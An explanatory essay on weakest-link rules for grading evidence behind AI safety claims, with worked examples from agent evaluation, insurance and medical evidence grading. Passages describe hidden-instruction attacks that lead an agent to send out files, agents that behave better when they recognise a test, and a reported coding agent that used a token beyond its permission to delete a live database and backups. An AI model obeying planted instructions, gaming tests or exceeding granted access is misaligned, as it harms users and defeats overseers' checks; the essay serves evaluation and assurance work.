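Singh and colleagues ran no new experiments for these cases. They used their own judgement to grade the test set-ups they describe, under stated conditions such as "if nobody has measured the timing". The grades don't apply to every use of CARLA or to any company's product. The cases show how the rule works but are not evidence that it predicts accidents.

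The same paper also grades eleven families of test environment, including simulators for drones and spacecraft, against a claim about real deployment in each field. No family reaches Strong for the match of its sensors and surroundings, the realism of its machinery, or transfer to the real world. Transfer is Weak or Absent in at least ten of the eleven. If a claim about real deployment always needs evidence of transfer, almost no family could support one above Weak without further work. This result depends on the paper's own grades for whole families, so a careful test within one family could do better.

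### The file-sending agent

In the invented case, the developer wants to write that its agent "does not send files out without permission". Clean runs can't prove that, so suppose the developer instead writes that the current version sends files out without permission in fewer than 1% of customers' tasks. Suppose also that the assessor's 300 tasks were all ordinary office requests.

The claim could be false despite 300 clean runs for at least five reasons. Each gives a necessary dimension, with a grade that follows the definitions above:

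| Dimension | How the claim could fail | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attack testing | A document contains hidden instructions to send a file to a stranger | Absent: no task included an attack |
| Match to real use | Customers have software and shared drives that the test machine lacks | Weak: the test environment differs from real use |
| Signs of test recognition | The agent notices that it is in a test and behaves better | Weak: the assessor saw only outputs, with no reasoning records and no view of the model |
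| Scoring | A file leaves and the scorer misses it | Moderate: the assessor checked half of the results by hand |
| Number of runs | The agent fails in 1% of tasks and was lucky | Moderate: 300 runs are only just enough to exclude 1%, and only if they are independent |

The ceiling is Absent. The tests don't support the claim, because hidden instructions are a well-known way to misuse an agent and nobody tried them, but this doesn't mean that the agent leaks files. If the assessor hadn't noted whether any task contained an attack, the grade would have been Unclear, with the same ceiling.

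Suppose the assessor runs another 29,700 ordinary tasks without a failure. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate for such tasks drops from about 1% to about 0.01%, and the rating for number of runs rises from Moderate to Strong. The ceiling is still Absent because none of the new tasks included an attack either.

A smaller claim does better without any new tests:

| Claim | Dimensions still necessary | Ceiling |
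|---|---|---|
| The agent sends files out without permission in fewer than 1% of customers' tasks | All five | Absent |
| It does so in fewer than 1% of customers' tasks when nobody is trying to trick it | All except attack testing | Weak |
| It does so in fewer than 1% of tasks like these in the test environment | Scoring and number of runs | Moderate |
| No file left without permission in the 150 runs that the assessor checked by hand | Scoring | Strong, if a reviewer can inspect the records |

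The third claim doesn't depend on whether the agent recognizes the test or how closely the test matches real use. An agent that behaves well because it has noticed the test will presumably behave well again in the same environment, so the claim about that environment could still be true.

The fourth claim covers only the 150 runs that somebody checked, so its grade for scoring rises from Moderate to Strong even though the assessor checked nothing further. This claim has the best grade of the four but is nearly useless to a customer, who cares about those runs only as a guide to what the agent will do next.

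Extra runs do help with the third claim, where the number of runs has one of the two lowest grades. The assessor would also have to improve the scoring, perhaps by checking enough randomly chosen results by hand to show that the automatic scorer misses very little. Improving only the scoring or only the number of runs would leave the ceiling at Moderate. To raise the ceiling for the second claim, the developer would have to provide both a more realistic environment and a way to tell whether the agent recognises tests.

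These grades are judgements about an invented case. Another assessor might grade the match to real use as Moderate if the differences were minor, or might add a dimension, such as whether the logs record every way a file could leave. The choice of dimensions can matter more than the grades. An assessor who never thought of hidden instructions would have put the first claim at Weak instead of Absent, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the omission. A reader checking a ceiling should therefore first ask what is missing from the list of necessary dimensions.

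### Adding a guard

A developer can also change the system so that the claim depends less on the AI's behavior. Singh and colleagues discuss guards such as a hardware switch that stops a robot before it leaves its permitted range. A safety claim about the guarded robot needs evidence that the guard's limits are right, that the guard detects when the robot reaches them, and that it can stop the robot in time. The claim may no longer need evidence that the robot's model perceives the world correctly.

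For the file-sending agent, the guard could be the gateway mentioned earlier, with the user signing each approval. It would then hardly matter whether the agent recognises tests, because the gateway would block any unapproved file, however the agent behaves. The assessor would instead have to grade things such as whether the gateway works, whether there is any way around it, and whether the agent could sign an approval itself.

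The guard helps only if it is independent of the agent. If the gateway relies on the agent's account of what the user allowed, the claim depends on the agent again. Singh and colleagues make the same point about a guard that shares a sensor with the robot, since someone who fools the sensor defeats both. Adding a guard doesn't automatically raise any grade, and the guard needs evidence of its own.

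### Tampering with the ceiling

Someone could falsify records to get a higher ceiling than the evidence supports. Singh and colleagues work out that inflating one grade is enough only if it is the sole lowest grade among the necessary dimensions. For the second claim about the file-sending agent, inventing reasoning records would not raise the ceiling, because the match to real use would still be Weak. The forger would have to falsify the evidence for that match as well.

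It would be easier to leave a dimension off the list, or to test one claim and publish another, since neither requires a false record. Singh and colleagues treat these as a separate kind of corruption, which a reviewer has to catch by comparing the published claim with the one the assessor graded. Checking that the logs are authentic would not help, because every log could be genuine.

### When the lowest rating hides a failure

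The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, also takes the lowest rating, but it rates a whole AI system and how an organisation built it. An assessor interviews people in different roles, from managers to users, and collects material such as data and code. The assessor then grades 41 topics across five stages, from the system's original purpose to its monitoring in use. Each topic gets one grade for the process and another for the outcome, for 82 grades in all.

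The lowest grade in a stage determines the rating of that stage:

| Lowest result within the stage | Stage rating |
|---|---|
| The assessor could not grade something for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: falls short of baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3: meets baseline expectations, but without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4: meets best practice |

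The lowest stage rating then becomes the overall rating. Unlike the rule in *AI Sandboxes*, this method does not have an assessor select the dimensions that matter for a particular claim. The designers meant all topics to have equal weight, so poor paperwork at the planning stage lowers the overall rating as much as having no way to switch off a harmful model.

The two lowest ratings cause a further problem because one is about access and the other is about the system. Suppose an assessor examines two tools that help an agency allocate housing, and neither supplier will share its training data. The first tool is otherwise excellent. The second has no plan for responding if it harms somebody, which the assessor grades as Lagging.

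| Stage | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem formulation | 4 | 4 |
| Data | 1 | 1 |
| Modelling | 4 | 4 |
| Testing | 4 | 4 |
| Deployment and monitoring | 4 | 2 |
| Overall | 1 | 1 |

Both tools get the overall rating "inadequate access", so a reader who sees only that rating would not know that the assessor found a serious fault in the second tool. Read literally, the written rules lead to two different overall ratings for the second tool. Under one rule, any stage rated 1 makes the overall rating 1, and under the next, any stage rated 2 makes it 2. Applying the rules in the order they appear gives 1.

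If readers saw only the overall rating, the supplier of a faulty tool could benefit from withholding a document. Withholding it would lower the rating from 2 to 1, but "inadequate access" may sound less damaging than a failure to meet baseline expectations.

The full report does show the fault, because DSSG's template prints the five stage ratings, including the 2 for deployment, next to the overall rating, followed by the grades for every topic. But if the missing document and the missing emergency plan both belonged to the deployment stage, that stage would get a 1 as well, and the fault would appear only in the topic grades and the recommendations.

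A better overall line would report both the known fault and the missing access, for example "falls short on deployment; data not assessed". Reversing the order of the two lowest ratings would not solve the problem, because the fault would then hide the missing access.

The rule in *AI Sandboxes* avoids this confusion because its grades describe only the evidence. The assessor would report any failure of the system separately. Singh and colleagues also list each dimension's grade next to the ceiling, so readers can see which dimension set it.

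### How the prototype was tested

The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried their method on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm, which had already taken it out of service. The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. The researchers interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency. They also used the first trial to develop the method, by designing the grading table and filling gaps in their questions.

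One interviewee thought the firm had built the tagging tool partly because managers were keen to show they were doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that it was feasible. A user at the housing agency wanted to know what effect the tool was having on people but had no way to find out.

The researchers also presented the method to six specialists in auditing, assurance or AI governance for about ten minutes, then took questions. The specialists generally expected trained assessors to find it easy to learn. Some warned that assessors might judge the same thing differently, and one said the resulting errors could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to this kind of outside assessment.

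Neither test shows that the overall ratings are accurate. No separate teams rated the same system to check for agreement, and the researchers describe their evidence as exploratory. They also did not collect the data, performance results or documents that the outcome grades are supposed to use. An assessor who was refused that material would apparently have to give both systems an overall rating of 1, regardless of what the assessor learned in the interviews. The tests are better evidence for the interview questions than for the rule that combines the grades.

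### A lowest score for the records

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) uses a minimum for a narrower purpose, to score whether the surviving records are complete enough to reconstruct the decision that a claim is about. Two tests may both report that an agent behaved safely, although one kept a record of every action and permission and the other kept little more than the word "pass".

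The method has eight properties, such as what the agent did, what it had permission to do, and whether anything suggests that it knew about the test. Each property has a short list of required records, and its score is the share of them that the test kept:

r = records kept ÷ records required

The bottleneck score, R_min, is the lowest r among the properties that the claim depends on. Suppose the claim about the file-sending agent depends on three of them, and the assessor kept these records:

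| Property | Required records | Kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The tool used, its inputs, the result, and what changed | All four | 1 |
| Permissions | The action requested, the decision, the rule applied, and on whose authority | The first two | 0.5 |
| Awareness of the test | Cues that gave the test away, signs that the agent noticed, and its reasoning | The cues only | 0.33 |

R_min, the lowest of the three scores, is 0.33, while their average is 0.61. Solozobov prefers the minimum because a complete log of the agent's actions can't make up for a missing record of what it was allowed to do. The method also includes an average, but Solozobov would report it only with the full list of scores.

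R_min depends partly on how finely someone has divided each list of required records, so it may not be more precise than a grade such as Weak, even though it is a number. A test that lacks one record scores 0.67 on a property with three required records and 0.75 on a property with four, even if the two missing records are equally important. The lists are Solozobov's own, and nobody has yet checked them against the judgement of other assessors.

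R_min is also untested, because the software released with the paper calculates something else. It makes twelve checks, awards 1, 0.5 or 0 for each, and averages the scores. It then limits the overall verdict if certain items are incomplete, which is closer to a lowest-grade rule. Solozobov ran it on four existing records of agent activity, one of them artificial, and their averages ranged from 0.458 to 0.833. None received the top verdict. The artificial record had the highest average and missed the top verdict only because its notes on how the agent would have acted under different rules or permissions were incomplete.

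Two public records, one of a coding agent and one of a web research agent, had the same average of 0.458 but different gaps. Only the coding record had no indication of who or what had scored the run. Someone trying to improve these records would learn more from the list of gaps than from an average or a minimum.

A high score does not make a claim true, since R_min would also be 1 for a fully recorded leak.

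## Arguments for and against taking the lowest grade

The case for capping a claim at its lowest grade has three premises:

1. The claim rests on this one argument.
2. Every dimension on the assessor's list is necessary to the argument.
3. Grades on different dimensions are comparable.

If an argument fails whenever the scoring is wrong, it deserves no more trust than the scoring, so the support for a claim is no stronger than the lowest grade in its argument. Michael Kane, who studied how people justify conclusions from educational tests, wrote that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not compensate for weaknesses in other parts. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes Kane's principle but points out that it assumes the parts form a single chain.

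Any of the premises can be false in an AI assessment. Even when they are all true, the support for a claim may be much weaker than the lowest grade suggests.

### When a claim has other support

Suppose a program contains 1,000 planted faults, and each of two checks misses 200 of them, or 20%. If their misses are independent, the second check overlooks 40 of the 200 faults that the first missed, so only 4% of the 1,000 escape both. If both checks miss the same faults, all 200 escape. An assessor who graded each check and took the lower grade would report the same result in both cases.

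Adding a second check can't let more faults through, because both checks would have to miss a fault, but it may well raise more false alarms. How much it helps depends on how often the two checks miss the same faults, which the assessor can measure by planting faults and counting how many both miss. Two AI judges built on the same model would probably miss more of the same faults than an AI judge and a program that monitors network traffic.

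The assessor should therefore take the lowest grade within each line of argument, not across all the evidence on file. For the file-sending agent, the grades might be:

| Line of argument | Scoring | Match to real use | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Six months of records from customers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The lowest of the four grades is Weak, but the customer records alone support the claim at Moderate. An unrealistic laboratory test that found no leaks doesn't make those records weaker evidence.

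It isn't always obvious whether two studies form one line of argument or two. Reynolds distinguishes three relations between them, using a law firm that wants an AI tool to draft research memos:

- **Composition:** one study's conclusion is a premise of the next. Benchmark scores might predict how many drafts have defects, and defects in drafts might predict defects after a lawyer's review. Both studies are necessary, so the lowest grade across both applies.
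- **Convergence:** separate studies bear on the same claim. Agreement between a benchmark and an expert assessment can strengthen the claim, but three tests built from the same source material are not three independent routes to it.
- **Replacement:** direct evidence from the place of use makes the earlier study unnecessary.

In Reynolds's constructed example of replacement, the firm runs the tool on 200 of its own requests about termination clauses. It finds substantive defects in 38 drafts before review and in one memo after review, which gives a 95% upper limit of 2.35% on the defect rate after review. The firm had decided in advance to tolerate 3%, so the result supports using the tool, with review, for such requests. The firm doesn't need to know whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general, and a weakness in the developer's benchmark no longer limits the claim.

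This success doesn't support the benchmark. The firm tested only one system, so its study can't show whether systems with higher benchmark scores produce better memos.

### When a dimension is not necessary

An assessor can decide whether a dimension belongs on the list by imagining that it fails completely while everything else holds. If the argument would still work, the dimension is at most useful, not necessary, and including it would set the ceiling too low. For example, an assessor can use reasoning records to find out whether an agent recognises tests, but could do without them if another method answered the question.

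A guard such as the gateway can replace evidence about the agent only if it blocks enough attempts on its own. The developer of the file-sending agent might claim that files leave without permission in fewer than 1% of tasks. If a gateway lets through at most 0.5% of unauthorised attempts, and the agent makes at most one attempt per task, the claim is true even if the agent tries every time, so the assessor needs no evidence that the agent behaves well.

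If the gateway lets through 5% of attempts, the claim is true only if the agent makes an attempt in fewer than a fifth of tasks. Evidence about the agent is still necessary, but it can be much less precise than before. In both cases, the gateway's miss rate has to apply to the attempts this agent would make, including any that go around the gateway.

Narrowing the claim also shortens the list, but Reynolds warns that an evaluator can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes.

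The danger is greatest when the developer chooses the claim after seeing the results. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of runs on each of ten kinds of task, and the assessor tests each kind 30 times. The chance of 30 clean runs on any given kind is about 4%, so 30 clean spreadsheet runs would be reasonable evidence for "it fails in fewer than 10% of spreadsheet tasks" if the developer had chosen that claim beforehand. But the chance that at least one of the ten kinds has a clean record is 35%, so a developer who picks a kind with a clean record after seeing the results, and makes the same claim about it, would often publish a false claim.

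Reynolds wants evaluators to write down the claim, the conditions for success and any fallback before they open the final test data. In the legal example, the tool does badly on a second type of request, about how much notice an employer must give. Of 200 memos, 18 still have a substantive defect after review. If the firm had specified the option in advance, it could fall back on using the tool only to suggest searches for those requests. It could not redefine the target afterwards to include only the requests that went well.

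### Whether grades are comparable

An ordinal scale ranks Weak below Moderate within a single dimension, but it doesn't show whether a Weak grade for scoring is worse than a Moderate grade for match to real use. The assessor has to know that before calling either one the weakest.

A developer who repairs the dimension with the lowest grade may spend money on the wrong one. An assessor might grade the scoring Weak because nobody documented it properly, yet think it has a 90% chance of being adequate. The match to real use might be well documented and graded Moderate, but have only a 60% chance of being close enough. If the two are independent, the chance that both are adequate is 54%. Perfect scoring would raise that to 60%, while a perfect match to real use would raise it to 90%.

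Scoring every dimension from 0 to 1 would not solve this. Reynolds notes that a change of 0.1 in benchmark accuracy is not equivalent to a change of 0.1 in the probability of a defect.

Reynolds separates the question of whether scores share a scale from the question of whether a good result on one dimension may make up for a bad result on another. By definition, nothing can make up for a bad result on a necessary dimension. In the legal example, a citation that leads nowhere is unacceptable in a final memo, however good the rest of the memo is.

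The best reply to the comparability objection is to define the grades by their effect on the claim. On every dimension, "weak" could mean that the assessor can describe a realistic way for the claim to be false and has little evidence to rule out that possibility. The definitions in *AI Sandboxes* partly do this, because they depend on whether the evidence covers the conditions that matter most. But they also depend on documentation, and a well-documented test can leave more doubt about the claim than a poorly documented one.

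The objection matters least at the bottom of the scale. If an assessor has no evidence on a necessary dimension, the argument has a gap, and how the other grades compare makes little difference.

### How far below the ceiling

If all the premises are true, the lowest grade gives an upper limit on the support, which is easiest to see with probabilities. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that each of n necessary links holds. The chance that they all hold lies within these limits:

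max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all hold ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If an argument depends on five links, each with a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is between 0.5 and 0.9. It is 0.9 if the links always fail together. If no two links ever fail together, the five 0.1 chances of failure add up to 0.5, leaving a 0.5 chance that all five hold. If the links are independent, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

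| Links, each with probability 0.9 | Failures overlap as little as possible | Independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The minimum is 0.9 in every row. It is a good estimate only when the links tend to fail together.

Multiplying the probabilities is not a safe alternative, because it assumes that the links are independent. The philosopher Lasonen-Aarnio (2009) explains in *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?* that the probabilities of separate statements don't determine the probability that they are all true. The calculation requires the probability of each statement given the ones before it. For example, snow and freezing temperatures tend to occur together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the probability of having both.

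The claim that the file-sending agent rarely leaks when nobody is trying to trick it has two Weak dimensions and two Moderate ones. If, purely for illustration, Weak means a probability of 0.6 and Moderate means 0.9, the chance that all four hold is between 0 and 0.6, and it is 0.29 if they are independent. For a claim with one Weak dimension and nothing else in doubt, the chance would be 0.6. Taking the lowest grade would give both claims a ceiling of Weak.

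A defender of the rule can reply that a ceiling is meant to be only an upper limit. That is correct, but a reader who sees "Moderate" will probably take it as the assessor's estimate. Assessors could help by stating how many necessary dimensions have the lowest grade and whether those dimensions are likely to fail together.

The upper limit also applies only to the argument. A claim can be true even if the argument for it fails, since an agent that nobody has tested properly may still be safe. If an argument has a 60% chance of holding, and the claim would still have a 70% chance of being true if it didn't, the claim's overall probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. An assessor who knew these probabilities could reasonably be more confident in the claim than in any argument for it. But the extra confidence would come from background knowledge, and the assessor should say so instead of attributing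 it to the tests.

### Sound links that do not form a chain

The calculation assumes that the list of links is complete. Reynolds gives an example of two sound results, neither of which concerns the fault that matters. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in memos drafted by a tool that looks up its own sources. Someone might conclude from these results that nearly all the reviewed memos are correct.

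However, on 20% of requests, the tool leaves out a court decision that the memo should have followed. The benchmark didn't test whether the tool could find the right cases, and the lawyers checked only for invented citations. So at most 80% of the final memos are free of substantive defects, which is below 90%, the lower of the two original figures. Multiplying 90% by 99% would be no better, because the two percentages measure different things.

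Legal research companies made a similar leap when they advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

A chain of evidence can fail even when its links connect. In a second example from Reynolds, a benchmark predicts how often several systems produce defective drafts, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects across all the systems. High-scoring systems mostly fail by omitting cases, which the lawyers often miss, while low-scoring ones mostly fail by inventing citations, which the lawyers easily catch.

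In a hypothetical example, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts over a set of requests, and the lawyers catch 5. A low-scoring system produces 90 over the same requests, and they catch 85. The lawyers therefore catch 90 of the 100 defective drafts. A firm that applied this 90% rate to the high-scoring system would expect them to miss one defective draft, but they would miss five.

Reynolds looks for such problems by comparing the end of one study with the start of the next. The comparison covers the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If any differ, the assessor needs evidence that the result carries over. Even when they all match, the assessor must also ask whether the two studies share data or assumptions, and whether the second result varies with something the first measured, as the lawyers' success rate did.

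The lowest-grade rule can handle these failures if the assessor lists each join as a necessary dimension. In the first legal example, nobody had evidence that the tool found the right cases, so that join would be graded Absent, which would make the ceiling Absent too. An assessor who listed only the two studies would have missed this gap.

### Pollock's weakest link principle

The philosopher John Pollock defended a stronger rule than the claim ceiling, one that sets an argument's actual strength and not just an upper limit. He was trying to build an artificial reasoner that could draw conclusions from uncertain information and withdraw them when it learned more. In Pollock (2001), *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, an argument is exactly as strong as its least justified premise or its weakest reasoning step, whichever is lower, as long as no other argument bears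 on the conclusion.

Pollock's main argument is about long deductions. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the chance that they are all true is only 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could rely on a conclusion deduced from all 100. Yet an engineer designing a bridge will use 100 separate measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock concludes that a valid deduction must be as strong as its weakest premise. He extends this to uncertain reasoning by treating each uncertain step as an if-then statement that is as strong as the reason behind it. The rest of the argument is then a deduction from the premises and these statements.

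The engineer may be confident for another reason. Engineers normally allow a safety margin, so a girder can be strong enough even if several measurements are slightly wrong. The bridge then doesn't depend on all 100 premises being exactly true.

Pollock's later paper, *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, gives a different reason for separating justification from probability. Necessary truths have a probability of 1, so if justification followed the rules of probability, people would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it. This is a good reason not to treat a grade of evidence as the probability of a claim, but it doesn't show that the risk of error stays the same as the number of uncertain premises grows.

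Lasonen-Aarnio splits Pollock's principle into two parts. The first, which she calls uncontroversial, is that a conclusion can't be better justified than the weakest premise or reasoning step it is based on. The second is that it can't be worse justified either. Critics object to the second part because small risks can accumulate over many premises. A claim ceiling requires only the first part, so the objection doesn't apply to it even if the critics are right.

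Her own objection starts with a lottery of a million tickets, each almost certain to lose. If someone is justified in believing that each ticket will lose, and deduction never weakens justification, they are also justified in believing that all the tickets will lose, although they know that one will win. Pollock avoids the contradiction by holding that the reasons for these beliefs defeat one another, so nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose.

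Lasonen-Aarnio worries that this answer leads to much wider scepticism. An author may have good evidence for every statement in a long book but also know that long books nearly always contain a mistake. By similar reasoning, the author might not be justified in believing any of them. Pollock tries to treat books and lotteries differently, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this forces him to draw arbitrary distinctions between lotteries. Likewise, when an assessor's report depends on 100 findings, each finding may deserve a high grade, but the assessor should be less sure that all of them are right.

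Pollock also denies that separate arguments for a conclusion add up, so he gives the conclusion the strength of the stronger argument. Independent reports of the same event seem to be a counterexample, and Pollock accepts that two people's agreement can be better evidence than either report. But he attributes the improvement to a separate fact about how often people are right when they agree. In a community where people confirm each other's stories only when the stories are invented, a second report would make the first less credible. Similarly, the 4% of faults missed by the two checks together depends on knowing that their mistakes were independent.

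Pollock's minimum applies only when there is no contrary evidence. A weaker opposing argument reduces the strength of the stronger one by subtraction. In an example from *An analysis of critical-link semantics with variable degrees of justification*, which examines his later theory, an argument of strength 0.8 opposed by one of 0.5 is left with 0.3. The weaker argument is left with 0, as are both arguments when they are equally strong. The article calls this counterintuitive, since it seems that an argument equal to its opponent should keep more strength than one that is weaker. In *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, Spohn makes the broader complaint that Pollock's theory can't justify its basic rules of inference.

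### Keeping the grades apart

Someone can accept that a strong dimension doesn't make up for a weak one and still object to reporting only the lowest grade. The CER framework for insuring AI losses, from Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, takes minimums in some places and avoids one in another. It gives three scores from 0 to 3 for a possible loss involving a company's own AI system:

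- C, for control boundary: whether technical limits kept the system within what it was allowed to do.
- E, for evidence reconstruction: whether the company's records show what the system did and how that caused the loss.
- R, for insurance response: whether the company has insurance that covers the loss.

C is the lowest score across the relevant ways the system could cause harm, which may be misuse by an authorised user, misbehaviour by the model, or manipulation from outside. A boundary that stops hackers but not the model's own mistakes gets its score for handling those mistakes. R is the lowest of four scores, based on whether the event triggers the policy, whether the policy covers that kind of loss, whether an exclusion applies, and whether the company can prove its case. Failing on any of these could leave the company without a payment.

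Leung and colleagues don't take the lowest of C, E and R, because each has a different remedy. The following combinations all have a lowest score of 1:

| C | E | R | Diagnosis | What to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Partially bounded | Technical limits on the system |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Unreconstructable | Records |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Controlled and retained | Insurance cover |

They apply the scores to the reported loss of a database at PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. According to its founder, a coding agent found an access token intended for other work and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent had been told not to touch the live system, but no technical barrier stopped it, so C is 0. Public accounts suggest that investigators could reconstruct most of what happened, so E is 2. R is 1 because some ordinary insurance policies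 might have covered the loss, though there is no public sign that the company had one designed for it.

An insurer could correctly take a single score of 0 as a warning, but PocketOS could not learn from it what to fix. Better records would not have fixed the main problem. The company needed to keep the token out of the agent's reach and store its backups where the same command couldn't delete them.

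The diagnosis alone can also hide problems. Any case with a C of 0 is "unbounded", even one with no records and no insurance. However, Leung and colleagues report all three scores next to the diagnosis.

Reynolds also opposes a single overall score because a report may make several claims with different results. The law firm's evidence supports using the tool for termination clauses and counts against using it for notice periods. The result is unresolved when the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results for termination clauses, because two of 200 reviewed memos have defects and the upper limit on the defect rate, 3.11%, is just above the firm's tolerance. If the firm judged the whole tool by its worst result, it would give up a use that the evidence supports.

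The CER framework is close to a lowest-grade rule. Leung and colleagues call a risk "transfer-aligned", meaning that the company can plausibly pass it to an insurer, only if C, E and R are all at least 2. A 3 for records can't make up for a 1 for control. Using only the lowest of the three scores would lead to the same yes-or-no decision, so the dispute over collapsing the grades is mostly about what to report.

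Leung and colleagues chose the threshold of 2 themselves and have not tested the framework on a large set of insurance claims. They also warn that if insurers use the threshold, companies will be tempted to keep only the records that make them look good. Publishing three scores instead of one would not remove that temptation, because a company would still need at least 2 on each.

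## Lowest-grade rules in medicine and engineering

Medical researchers and engineers used lowest-grade rules long before AI assessors did. Studies in medicine have measured how often assessors agree and how the resulting ratings are distributed. NASA adopted a lowest-grade rule for its simulations and later dropped it.

### Evidence for a medical decision

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, researchers first define the patients, treatments and outcomes the question covers, then rate the evidence for each outcome separately because its quality often varies. The overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision.

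Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, rates outcomes as critical, important or not important. Deaths and strokes are typical critical outcomes, but a frequent minor side effect or the cost of treatment can also be critical.

Suppose a panel is deciding whether to recommend a drug that prevents strokes:

| Outcome | Importance | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
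| Stroke | Critical | High |
| Death | Critical | Moderate |
| Serious bleeding | Critical | Low |
| Indigestion | Important | Very low |

The overall rating is low because of the evidence on bleeding. The evidence on indigestion is even weaker, but it doesn't affect the overall rating because the panel doesn't consider indigestion critical.

Taking the lowest grade makes sense here because the panel has to weigh benefits against harms. If the drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients but causes from 2 to 40 serious bleeds, even perfect evidence about strokes can't show whether patients are better off taking it. Someone who only wants to know whether the drug prevents strokes can use the high rating for that outcome instead of the overall rating.

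The panel could raise the overall rating to moderate without new evidence by deciding that bleeding is important but not critical. Cochrane reviewers list the main outcomes at the start, which makes such a change easier to spot.

In GRADE, weaknesses in the evidence for a single outcome accumulate, and the lowest-grade rule applies only when the panel combines outcomes. The criteria in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* include five kinds of weakness, such as biased studies and imprecise results, and three features that can count in favour of the evidence, such as a very large effect. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and normally drops one level for each serious weakness, so three serious weaknesses would take it down to very low.

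### A trial with one bad domain

Reviewers use Cochrane's RoB 2 tool to judge how likely it is that bias has distorted a result from a randomised trial. They rate five domains: how the trial assigned patients to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. They rate each domain "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

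*Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport* rated a study as low risk overall only if all five domains were low risk. A study was high risk if any domain was high risk or if several had "some concerns", so the overall rating could be worse than that of any single domain.

*Effectiveness of wearable technology‐based physical activity interventions for adults* describes a simpler rule, in which the highest risk in any domain determines the overall risk. If both teams followed their descriptions exactly, the first would rate a trial with some concerns in three domains "high risk", and the second would rate it "some concerns".

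ROBINS-I, a similar tool for non-randomised studies, also ties the overall rating to the worst domain. If one domain is at serious risk of bias, the study is at serious risk or worse.

It makes sense to let the weakest domain decide the overall grade. If half the patients taking a drug drop out because it makes them ill, perfect randomisation at the start of the trial can't show how those patients fared.

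### How often assessors agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two assessors with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Two reviewers on the same team often agree well. The kappa for RoB 2 ratings was 0.91 in the review of professional sport programmes. In *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*, two reviewers agreed on 83% of domain ratings, with a kappa of 0.73.

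Reviewers from different teams can agree far less. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compares Cochrane authors' ratings of physical therapy trials with those of outside reviewers who used the same tool, the predecessor of RoB 2. The overall ratings were:

| | Low risk | Unclear | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane authors | 9 | 33 | 66 |
| Outside reviewers | 3 | 74 | 31 |

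The kappa was 0.02. If the researchers used the standard formula above, the two groups agreed on about 43 of the 108 trials, compared with about 42 expected by chance. The comparison with the higher kappas isn't entirely fair, because the tool and the trials were different. But colleagues can discuss borderline cases and settle on shared habits, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a stranger would conclude.

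In 45 trials, the Cochrane authors chose "high" and the outside reviewers chose "unclear", so most of their disagreement was about whether a study had a known fault or had merely left something unreported. Merging "unclear" and "high" would have raised raw agreement to at least 89%, but chance would also have produced 89%, because almost all trials would have been in the merged category.

A lowest-grade rule can increase disagreement between assessors. If two assessors agree on each of five domains 83% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five for only 39% of studies. Many of the disagreements don't affect the overall rating because they don't change the worst domain rating. But when a study is sound in four domains and borderline in the fifth, the overall rating depends only on how each assessor rates the fifth. In the physical therapy study, the median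 kappa for single domains was 0.19, which is poor but better than the 0.02 for the overall rating.

Assessors may also not be using the tool they name. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* cites a study of 208 published reviews supposed to have used RoB 2. In 34% of them, the researchers couldn't assess whether the reviewers had followed the guidance, in some cases because the reviewers had used the older tool. *Effects of movement behaviors on preschoolers’ cognition* may be another case. Its reviewers name RoB 2 and report a kappa of 0.78, but they grade trials as "low", "high" or "unclear", which are the older tool's grades.

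### When most reviews get the lowest rating

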